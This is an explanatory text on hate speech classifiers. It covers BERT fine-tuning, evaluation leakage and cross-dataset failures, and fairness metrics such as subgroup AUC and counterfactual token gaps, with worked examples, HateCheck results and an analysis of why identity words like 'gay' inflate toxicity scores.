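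Even these figures may overstate how well the classifier performs. The team held out a tenth of the tweets while comparing classifiers, but trained the final one on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. The paper doesn't make clear which step produced the published scores.

Many of the errors are typical of a classifier that relies on word weights. A tweet that called everyone except Anglo-Saxon Protestants "foreign filth" contained no slur, and the classifier labelled it "neither". It labelled quoted rap lyrics as hate speech. It also misclassified a harmless tweet by a gay man who was delighted to see an openly queer actor in a leading role, probably because of the words "gay" and "queer". Other apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes. They had applied the hate speech label to a tweet that called curiosity a bitch, so the classifier was marked wrong for putting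 it in the offensive class.

### Words in context

Google first trained BERT, a transformer, on about 3.3 billion words of English from Wikipedia and a collection of books, largely by hiding words and having it predict them from the rest of the sentence. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a smaller set of labelled posts. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, fine-tuned BERT on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues and on an extended version of Waseem and Hovy's set.

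The model first splits a post into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "Cake" is one token, while a word outside the model's vocabulary, as "finna" might be, becomes two or more. Each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. The post then passes through 12 layers. In each layer, the model recalculates every token's vector using information from the other tokens, giving more weight to those it treats as relevant. By the last layer, the vector for "gay" in the couple's post also reflects "couple", "neighbours" and "cake", so it differs from the vector for "gay" in an insult. The model can also distinguish "Muslims are welcome here, racists are not" from the same sentence with "Muslims" and "racists" swapped.

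BERT also puts a special marker in front of every post. The marker has no meaning of its own, so after 12 layers its vector can serve as a summary of the whole post. The final layer works much like logistic regression, except that it attaches weights to the 768 numbers in this summary instead of to words. It computes one sum z for each class and turns the sums into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

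probability of class k = e^(z of class k) / (sum of e^z over all classes)

If the couple's post gets sums of 0.5 for hate speech, 0.2 for offensive and 2.0 for neither, the probabilities are 16%, 12% and 72%. The cross-entropy loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's label. If that label is "neither", the loss is 0.33. If the annotator wrongly chose "hate speech", the loss is 1.83, and training will push the model towards that mistake. Training adjusts about 110 million numbers across all 12 layers, each by a tiny amount.

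BERT's earlier training on general English makes up for a shortage of labelled posts. With only a tenth of the training tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, BERT reached an F1 score of almost 87, while a reconstruction of the 2017 classifier reached 72. With all of the training tweets, BERT's best version reached 92 and the reconstruction reached 84.

But that best version labelled 90 of the 142 hateful tweets in the test set (63%) as merely offensive, so it found at most 37% of the hate speech. Davidson and colleagues had reported 61% for their classifier. Mozafari and colleagues call their F1 a macro average, which gives all three classes equal weight, but with so many hateful tweets missed, a macro average could not be higher than about 85. The 92 is presumably weighted by class size, in which case it mostly reflects BERT's success at recognising offensive tweets.

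A model that can use context may not do so. If one word is enough to predict most of the labels, a model that relies on that word will have a low loss. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which fine-tuned transformers paid disproportionate attention to words associated with hate, even where those words did not determine whether a post was hateful.

### Leaks and familiar authors

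Researchers usually shuffle a dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. The test posts were collected with the same search terms and labelled by the same annotators as the training posts, and were often written by the same people, so a shortcut that works in training will also work in the test.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two neural networks whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. In both cases, information from the test tweets had leaked into training. The first network used word vectors derived from all the labelled tweets, including those in the test set. When Arango and colleagues derived the vectors from the training tweets alone, macro-averaged F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1. For the second network, the developers had made three copies of every hateful tweet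 to balance the classes before splitting the data. If 85% of the data goes into training, a hateful test tweet has a 98% chance of having a copy there. When Arango and colleagues made the copies after the split, F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

The dataset's author bias still raised the corrected scores. Arango and colleagues considered a program that ignores the text of a tweet and labels it hateful only if it came from one of the two people behind most of the hateful tweets. They calculated that this program would have an F1 of 87%, higher than either of the corrected networks.

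Splitting the tweets so that no author appeared in both training and test data lowered macro F1 to 44 for one network and 35 for the other. The networks caught only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets, respectively. Memorising authors is probably only part of the explanation. Most of the hateful training tweets still came from a couple of people who kept returning to a couple of subjects, so the networks had little chance to learn what other people's hate speech looks like.

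### From one dataset to another

A stricter test is to train on one dataset and test on another. Arango and colleagues trained both networks on all of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, then tested them on 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women. The networks detected about 13% of the hateful tweets, and macro F1 was 47.

To reduce author bias, the team limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' set. On the competition tweets, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 for one network and 62 for the other, although the new training set was half as large. The team presents this as a substantial improvement, but much of the gain came from flagging more tweets, both hateful and harmless. The false positive rate rose from 4% to 58% for the first network and from 6.5% to 67.5% for the second.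 Macro F1, which also takes harmless tweets into account, rose only to 52 and 54.

More recent models also do much better on some datasets than on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, tested four existing detectors on four datasets. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which is based on a successor to BERT, had an F1 of 90.8 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets but 68.8 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, scored 85.3 on hate speech written by language models and 55.5 on Measuring Hate Speech. Detoxify ranked first on Measuring Hate Speech but last on the other three datasets. Some of this variation may come from how the team prepared the data, since Measuring Hate Speech uses a continuous score, and researchers must choose a cutoff for what counts as hateful before they can measure a detector's accuracy. Still, detectors' ranking on one dataset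 is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

A classifier trained on many pooled datasets can still do poorly on posts from a new source. In *Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, Keehnen, Kumova Metin and colleagues (2026) used MetaHate, a collection of 36 English datasets, to train HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on text from abusive Reddit communities. Macro F1 was about 0.86 on MetaHate but 0.51 on Bluesky posts about the 2024 European football championship. On the Bluesky posts, the classifier caught two of the five that were hateful and flagged 131 harmless ones. Five hateful posts are far too few to estimate recall, but the false alarms show that nearly all the posts it flagged were harmless.

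HateBERT's result on MetaHate itself also looks suspicious. When Keehnen and colleagues checked 600 of its posts by hand, they judged 76 of the labels, or 12.7%, to be wrong. By that standard, a classifier that made no mistakes would agree with only about 87% of the labels. HateBERT agreed with 90.5%, which suggests it had learned some of the annotators' errors.

A classifier may learn the sentence pattern that dataset builders used to search for posts. *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of tweets in which gay people, lesbians, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a negative verb, as in the invented example "Women ruin every workplace." The builders searched for this pattern because implicit hate is otherwise very hard to find. Parent and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on the set, then tested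 them on tweets with more varied sentences.

| Macro F1 | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested on the same kind of sentence | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Tested on varied sentences | 53.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Varied sentences, only hate against groups seen in training | 58.3 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
| Varied sentences, after adding some to the training data | 64.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

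With two classes of about equal size, guessing would give an F1 of about 50, so the support vector machine and the random forest did barely better than guessing on varied sentences. The new tweets also attacked groups that were missing from the training data, but this explains only part of the drop, as the third row shows. Adding a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data recovered most of the lost performance, so the varied tweets are not much harder in themselves.

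Parent and colleagues conclude that the search pattern had biased the dataset. That is plausible, but the two sets differed in more than their sentence patterns. The original set contrasted hate against a group with harmless tweets, while the varied set contrasted it almost entirely with other kinds of abuse and was labelled by different annotators. The added tweets could therefore have taught the classifiers this new distinction as well as new sentence patterns. But when the team replaced the other abuse with harmless tweets, two of the three classifiers did even worse, so the harder distinction can't be the main cause of their poor performance.

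*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) tested two versions of BERT that had F1 scores of 0.875 and 0.830 on general Polish hate speech. Both did much worse on misogyny, but improved considerably at detecting it after fine-tuning on misogynistic posts. For a moderation team, this means labelling some posts from its own platform before relying on someone else's classifier.

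### What researchers use now

Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) reports that 55.4% of them used transformers or large language models, the much larger transformers behind chatbots. The share is probably higher among recent studies, since the review period starts before BERT existed. Researchers can fine-tune a large language model, as they do with BERT, or give it a post with instructions and ask for a label.

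Word-weight classifiers are still used because they need little computing power. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares 38 models, from traditional methods to transformers. On a merged set of 48,049 posts, RoBERTa, the successor to BERT, reached an F1 of 92.6, but carefully tuned traditional models often offered a better balance between performance and computing power.

The test data have changed less than the models. Most of that merged set comes from the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and by Waseem and Hovy. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) presents another classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, where earlier systems had already reached F1 scores between 90 and 94. At that level, another point of F1 may only mean that a classifier more closely matches how a few hundred CrowdFlower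 workers labelled tweets in the 2010s.

Only 30.4% of the 56 studies in the review fully addressed implicit hate, and only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Vergani notes that studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report such an analysis.

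## How unequal errors are measured

A classifier can label most posts correctly and still flag many harmless posts that mention a particular group. Suppose it labels 1,000 posts, 100 hateful and 900 harmless, and 40 of the harmless posts mention gay people. It flags 20 of those 40 but only 25 of the other 860 harmless posts, and it misses 20 of the hateful ones. Its accuracy is 93.5% and its overall false positive rate is 5%, but its false positive rate for posts that mention gay people is 50%. Eliminating all 20 of those false positives would raise accuracy by only two percentage points.

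*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on text written by language models. All but one did badly on texts about gay people. Perspective API correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them, but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". Only about one in seven of these flags was right.

### Comparing error rates

The simplest remedy is to calculate the error rates separately for each identity term. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, then added up how far each term's rate was from the overall rate:

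False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates on the whole test set, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates on posts that contain the term t. Σ denotes the sum of the differences over all terms. Both sums are 0 if the classifier makes each kind of error equally often for every term, an ideal known as *equality of odds*.

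Suppose a test set has equally many harmless posts for each of three terms, and the false positive rates are 30% for "gay", 8% for "Muslim" and 4% for "Christian". The overall rate is 14%, so the false positive equality difference is 16 + 6 + 10 = 32 percentage points, or 0.32. Half of that total comes from "Muslim" and "Christian", the two terms with below-average rates. So the sum doesn't show which group the errors affect, or whether its posts are flagged too often or too rarely.

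The sum also grows with the number of terms. If the researchers added three more terms with the same three rates, the sum would double to 0.64, although the classifier would be no more uneven. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, criticise both sums for this and divide them by the number of groups. They also recommend publishing the result for each group, because an average can hide a large gap that affects only one group. Ratios can make a small difference look large. A false positive rate of 0.2% is twice a rate of 0.1%, but the difference is only one more false alarm per thousand harmless posts.

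Error rates also depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold that made a classifier's false positive and false negative rates equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments. A site with a different threshold could find larger or smaller gaps.

Mistakes in the labels can also distort these comparisons. Suppose annotators wrongly label 20 of 100 harmless posts about gay people as hateful, and a classifier flags exactly those 20. Its measured false positive rate is 0%, while the true rate is 20%. If annotators make this mistake more often for one group than for others, the measured rates can be equal even when the true rates differ.

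### Comparing scores without a threshold

AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment has a lower score than a randomly chosen hateful one. An AUC of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve. Borkan and colleagues adapted it to compare comments that mention a group, the *subgroup*, with all other comments, the *background*. Their three versions can be worked out by hand for these ten invented comments:

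| Comment | Mentions gay people? | Label | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The library shuts at six." | No | Harmless | 0.05 |
| "Did anyone record the match?" | No | Harmless | 0.20 |
| "That referee was useless." | No | Harmless | 0.35 |
| "Decent landlords don't rent to foreigners." | No | Hateful | 0.60 |
| "Muslims are vermin." | No | Hateful | 0.85 |
| "Two gay dads run the bakery." | Yes | Harmless | 0.50 |
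| "My gay son starts college today." | Yes | Harmless | 0.65 |
| "I'm gay and I vote here." | Yes | Harmless | 0.75 |
| "Gay people shouldn't be allowed to teach." | Yes | Hateful | 0.78 |
| "Gay people are disgusting." | Yes | Hateful | 0.95 |

Each version counts the pairs in which the harmless comment has the lower score, but takes the two comments from different parts of the table:

| Measure | Harmless comments | Hateful comments | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
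| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall AUC | All | All | 22 of 24 | 0.92 |
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC | Subgroup | Background | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| BNSP AUC | Background | Subgroup | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

*BPSN* stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means hateful and "negative" means harmless. A low value indicates a risk of false positives for the group. Here, the comments about the gay son and the gay voter both score higher than the hateful comment about landlords, so any threshold low enough to catch the landlord comment will also flag those two. *BNSP*, "background negative, subgroup positive", is the reverse, and a low value means that the classifier may miss hateful comments about the group. A low subgroup AUC means that the classifier has trouble telling hateful comments about the group from harmless ones.

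In this example, the classifier scores all the comments about gay people too high but ranks them perfectly among themselves, so subgroup AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. An early version of Perspective API showed a similar pattern on Borkan and colleagues' test sentences. For "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 but BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence from the background more often than not.

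All three values can be 1 even if the classifier gives one group higher scores, as long as no harmless comment overtakes a hateful one. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the *average equality gap*, which compares like with like:

Average equality gap = ½ − probability that a background comment outscores a subgroup comment

They calculate the gap once for harmless comments and once for hateful ones. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means the subgroup's scores are higher. In the invented set, every harmless comment about gay people scores higher than every harmless background comment, so the gap for harmless comments is 0.5, the maximum. For hateful comments it is 0.25, because the background comment scores higher in one pair out of four.

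A site can see no false positives even when a classifier's BPSN AUC is bad. At a threshold of 0.8, the default in Coral's comment system, the classifier would flag none of the harmless comments in the table and would miss one hateful comment in each half. The error rates for the two halves would be equal. A site that has already chosen a threshold therefore needs the error rates at that threshold as well as the AUCs.

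Who is harmed by unequal errors depends on how a site uses the classifier's scores, which these numbers don't measure. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores comments with the word "gay" too high. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people who use the word have harmless comments removed. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones as they go, harmless comments with the word appear sooner and other people wait longer for theirs to appear.

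### The trouble with pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues originally proposed a single number for each group, *pinned AUC*. To calculate it, they combined comments that mention the group with an equally large sample of all comments, then took the AUC of the mixture. This reveals some shifts in a group's scores that a separate AUC for each group would miss. But *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that the number also depends on how many of the group's comments in the test set are toxic.

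The reason is that pinned AUC is a weighted average:

pinned AUC = w₁ × background AUC + w₂ × subgroup AUC + w₃ × BPSN AUC + w₄ × BNSP AUC

Each weight is the share of all harmless–toxic pairs that belong to that type. The background here is the sample of all comments. In a balanced test set, each weight is 25%. The team randomly removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", which lowered the weight of BPSN AUC to about 17%. Because the early version of Perspective API scored lowest on BPSN AUC, its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed.

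The share of real comments that are toxic varies widely between groups, so the team recommends reporting the separate AUCs instead. Hartmann and colleagues still used pinned AUC in *Lost in Moderation*, but their data had equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts for each group, which avoids this distortion.

### Changing only the identity term

Real comments about two groups differ in more than the group they mention. If people mostly discuss Muslims under articles about war and Christians under articles about village fairs, a classifier sensitive to words about violence will flag more harmless comments about Muslims, even if it ignores the word "Muslim". A *template test* removes such differences by putting different identity terms into the same sentence. Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 examples this way, half of them toxic, from templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask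 me anything" and "I hate all [identity]".

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the comparison into a measure that also works on real comments. A classifier has *counterfactual token fairness* if swapping one identity term for another never changes its score by more than a small tolerance. The size of any violation is the *counterfactual token fairness gap*:

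gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f(x) is the score of the original comment, and x′ stands for each version with a different identity term. One of their classifiers scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98. Replacing "gay" with "Muslim" lowered the score to 0.46, with "Jewish" to 0.28, with "Christian" to 0.04 and with "straight" to 0.02. The differences are 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, so the gap over these four swaps is their average, 0.78.

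This calculation needs no labels, so it is useful when annotators' judgments are in doubt, but someone must still decide which swaps should leave the score unchanged. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scores them equally is wrong. Garg and colleagues expected this problem to be rarer in harmless comments, so they concentrated on those and used only comments of up to ten tokens.

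A gap of 0 does not guarantee equal error rates. A classifier that ignores the word "Muslim" but reacts to words about violence would have no gap but would still wrongly flag comments about Muslims more often. Conversely, a classifier could label every comment in a test set correctly and still change its answer when a researcher swaps the identity terms.

Template sentences are also short and artificial, and small changes in wording can affect the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 43 variants of five of Dixon and colleagues' templates, keeping much the same meaning. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". With the new wording, the false positive equality difference of a RoBERTa classifier fell by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, and the false negative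 equality difference more than doubled, from 1.22 to 2.77. False positives still varied more between terms than false negatives did, so the broad conclusion held. One of the five templates also supplied about 95% of the test sentences, so the original totals mostly reflected how the classifier handled that one pattern.

Borkan and colleagues' Civil Comments data consists of real comments, with group labels that cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms would miss. The two versions of Perspective API they tested performed worse on these comments than on template sentences, and performance varied more between groups, although the groups with the worst results were largely the same. Only 1,291 comments mentioned heterosexual people, and about 290 of those were toxic, so error rates for groups with so few comments are less certain.

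### Excess error within a template

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, use a measure that works with labels instead of scores, which suits large language models that give a verdict on each post. For each sentence template, they compare the classifier's error on one group with its average error on the other groups, then average the differences over all templates:

Δ₉ = (1 / |T|) × Σₜ [ eₜ₉ − (1 / (|G| − 1)) × Σₕ eₜₕ ]

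The subscript 9 stands for the group of interest, and h runs over all the other groups. T is the set of templates, G is the set of groups, and vertical bars around a set mean the number of items in it. The error e is 1 if the classifier gets a template wrong for a given group and 0 if it gets it right.

Given the hateful template "I can't stand [identity]", a classifier might miss the version about women but catch the versions about Muslims and immigrants.

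| Group | Error | Average error for the other two groups | Excess error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 1 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | 1 |
| Muslims | 0 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Immigrants | 0 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the classifier missed only the versions about women in 2 out of 20 hateful templates and made no other errors, the excess false negative rate would be 10 percentage points for women and −5 points for each of the other groups. Wang and Song calculate excess false positive rates separately, from harmless templates.

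The excess errors always add up to zero across the groups. They do not measure how well a classifier works overall, because one that missed every hateful sentence would still have an excess error of 0 for each group.

### HateCheck

Wang and Song took their templates from *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English test cases. Most hate speech datasets give a classifier one overall score, but *HateCheck* shows which kinds of sentence the classifier gets wrong. It has 29 *functional tests*, each for one kind of expression. Eighteen cover hateful expressions such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word.

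The team drew up a list of 59 possible tests from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, most of whom had been targets of it themselves. It kept only tests with clear right answers, which excluded tests of humour, for example. It then wrote 3,901 cases, mostly by filling in templates for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

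Five trained annotators checked each case, and their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.93. In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The team removed those cases and all others made from the same templates, 173 in total, so that no group would lose more cases than another.

The first results, published in 2021, covered four classifiers. Two were BERT models trained on different tweet datasets, one from Davidson and colleagues and the other from Founta and colleagues. The other two were commercial products, Perspective API's "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, Two Hat's moderation service.

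| Share classified correctly (%) | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Neutral, e.g. "I live with two [identity]" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive, e.g. "I love [identity]" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate, e.g. "No [identity] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
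| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

SiftNinja did well on most harmless cases only because it flagged so little, and it missed 91% of the hateful ones. The other three classifiers flagged more than half of the harmless cases. They seemed to flag hateful phrases without accounting for surrounding words that reversed the meaning.

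The BERT models' accuracy also varied by group. On identical templates, the model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about each of the other six groups. Perspective API correctly classified about 80% for all seven groups. But more than three quarters of these sentences are hateful, so the figures mainly reflect missed abuse and are a poor measure of false positives.

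These results are now out of date. The four language models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 all scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases. Progress has been uneven, though, and counterspeech that quotes hate was still the hardest test for all three of the older language models in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025).

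A high score on *HateCheck* shows only that a classifier lacks the weaknesses covered by the benchmark's 29 tests. The test cases average nine words and include no surrounding conversation. None of the tests is about dialect, so a classifier could pass them all and still flag harmless posts in African American English (AAE). *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten other languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

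### When the test items differ between groups

Even in *HateCheck*, simply comparing groups' false positive rates can mislead, because the harmless test cases are only partly matched across groups. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) counts 178 harmless cases about gay people and 106 about immigrants. Every group has the same 96 harmless template sentences, but the remaining 82 cases for gay people and 10 for immigrants don't have exact counterparts in all the other groups. Many of these contain reclaimed slurs, or words such as "queer" used in a sense unrelated to the group.

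Suppose a classifier correctly labels all the shared sentences, which differ only in the identity term, but wrongly flags half of the others. Its false positive rate would be 23% (41 of 178) for gay people and 5% (5 of 106) for immigrants, even though it treated the two groups identically in the shared sentences. The gap would come from the larger number of difficult sentences about gay people.

Wang and Song found a gap of this kind for one of their models, GLM-5.3-Flash. It flagged 13 of the 125 harmless cases about Black people (10.4%), but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 cases contained reclaimed slurs. On the shared templates, the excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), so most of the apparent gap came from the choice of test items.

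The eight errors would still do harm, because posts that reclaim a slur would be flagged, and Black users write such posts more often than other people do. A measure that compares only identical sentences leaves out language that one group uses and others don't, including reclaimed slurs and most features of a dialect, so researchers have to test for errors on that language separately.

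## Why identity words raise a post's score

A classifier can learn to flag the word "gay" even if annotators labelled every training post correctly. It happens in four steps:

1. People who attack a group usually name it, so the name appears in many abusive posts.
2. The training data contains few harmless posts with the same name.
3. Training therefore gives the name a high positive weight.
4. A new harmless post with the word then starts from a high score, and its other words have to bring the score down. A short post has few other words.

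*Hating who?* (Yoder, 2022) gives evidence for the first step. Yoder's team looked for the words most typical of hate against each group, using datasets in which annotators had recorded the target of each hateful post. Many were names for the group, often derogatory, and others were topics, such as "bathroom" in hate against LGBTQ people. Classifiers trained on hate against one group also did poorly on hate against other groups, as one would expect if they had learned names and topics more than general hostility.

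### "I am a gay man"

Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit found that early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In the training set of 127,820 comments, they found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

These two figures are enough to estimate how strongly the word counts as evidence of toxicity. In the team's test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share holds for the training data, 100,000 comments break down as follows:

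| | Toxic | Harmless | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All comments | 9,600 | 90,400 | 100,000 |
| Comments with "gay" | 288 | 212 | 500 |
| Share with "gay" | 3% | 0.235% | 0.5% |

The word is therefore almost 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. The natural logarithm of that ratio is its *log-odds weight*:

weight = ln(share of toxic comments with the word / share of harmless comments with the word) = ln(3 / 0.235) ≈ 2.55

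The odds that a comment is toxic, ignoring its words, are 9,600 to 90,400, and the logarithm of those odds is −2.24. Adding the weight of "gay" gives 0.31, which corresponds to a probability of 58%, the same as the share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic (288 of 500). A classifier that used only this word would flag every comment containing it at a threshold of 0.5.

The same calculation for other words in the team's table gives very different weights:

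| Word | In toxic comments | In all comments | Estimated toxic share of comments with the word | Log-odds weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% | 2.55 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 2.16 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 1.77 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% | 1.09 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 0.81 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% | 0.28 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% | 0.17 |
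| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | −0.44 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | −1.17 |

The published percentages are rounded, so these weights are rough. The weight for "gay" could be between about 2.0 and 3.3, and the weight for "bisexual" is based on about 38 comments, of which perhaps one was toxic. "Black" and "white" have small weights here, probably because Wikipedia editors also use them for colours.

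The actual classifier was a convolutional neural network, which scans short runs of words and has no single weight for "gay", so it could have learned to distinguish the word's use in an insult from its use in a statement about oneself. But the training data contained only about 270 harmless comments with the word. Dixon and colleagues argue that with so few, the network had no error signal that would force it to make the distinction, so it overgeneralised. Length probably made matters worse, because toxic comments on talk pages tend to be short, the network was sensitive to length, and "I am a gay man" is only five words long.

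The team also tested this explanation. Adding harmless text that contained the affected words made the false positive rates more even across terms, while adding the same amount of randomly chosen text did not. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused at least part of the problem. Some differences remained, so something else may have contributed.

The problem barely affected the overall false positive rate. If the team's test comments had the same mix as the training data, flagging every harmless comment containing the word "gay" would have raised the rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

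### "You are a good woman"

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, found a similar error in classifiers trained to detect sexism, which labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. They trained the classifiers on an extended version of Waseem and Hovy's dataset with the racist tweets removed, which left about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist.

The team trained three kinds of neural network: a convolutional network, one that processed the tweet word by word, and one that did so in both directions and gave some words more weight than others (*attention*). Each started from either random word vectors or one of two sets of vectors already trained on a large body of text. They trained every combination ten times and averaged the results.

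To test them, the team generated 1,152 sentences from templates such as "You are a [adjective] [identity term]". The sentences came in 576 pairs that differed only in gender, with "man" in one and "woman" in the other, for example, so half were about men and half about women. The overall false positive rate therefore lies halfway between the two groups' rates, and the false positive equality difference equals the gap between them.

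| | Trained on sexist tweets | Trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC on ordinary test tweets | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| AUC on the generated sentences | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 13.6 to 36.5 points | 0.1 to 4.5 points |

All the gaps in the first column disadvantaged sentences about women. The smallest, 13.6 points, is not impressive, because that network could barely tell abusive sentences from harmless ones (its AUC on the generated sentences was 0.54). The network with the largest gap used attention. Park and colleagues suggest that concentrating on a few words makes networks better at finding both useful and misleading clues. Pretrained word vectors also tended to widen the gap, although they improved overall performance.

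The networks trained on Founta and colleagues' 60,000 tweets did far better. Park and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size, balance and collection method. The labels may also help explain it. A tweet can hardly count as sexist without being about gender, but most tweets in Founta and colleagues' abusive classes contain swear words or insults that identify them whether or not they mention women. The word "woman" is therefore less useful to a network learning to classify those tweets.

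A small gender gap is also weak evidence that a model treats other groups fairly. In *HateCheck*, the BERT model trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets wrongly flagged about four in ten neutral sentences that named a protected group.

### The same words in recent tests

Transformers learn to rely on identity terms even though they can take context into account. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for words that changed the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa models trained on Civil Comments. Terms for sexual orientation shifted the predicted probability by 49 percentage points in BERT and 48 in RoBERTa. Terms related to race shifted it by about 49 points in both, and religious terms by about 43. Derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which should affect the prediction, shifted it by about 66. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes the link between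 identity terms and toxicity labels as a common cause of false positives, including on anti-racist posts.

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts about 34 groups. Six language models wrote the texts in response to prompts such as "Say something positive about [identity group]" and "Say something toxic about [identity group]", and three of the researchers labelled them. Perspective API's F1 score ranged from 0.933 on texts about Christians to 0.667 on texts about gay people. This weakness did not appear in human-written comments, where its score was higher on those about gay people (0.804) than on those about straight people (0.757).

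Shen and colleagues also removed one word at a time from 1,000 of the texts and recorded how much the score changed. "Gay" had more influence than any other word on Perspective API, on OpenAI's moderation service and on TweetHate, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets. That is not necessarily an error, because in a hateful text about gay people the word identifies the target, and removing it can turn hate speech into a plain insult.

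The September 2026 rerun, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, reported that Perspective API flagged texts about gay people correctly 87 times and falsely 508 times. The team generated new texts with the same prompts and nine language models, three of them newer. GPT-5-mini, itself a language model, did most of the labelling. The team suggests that the detectors learned "gay" as an insult from old online forums.

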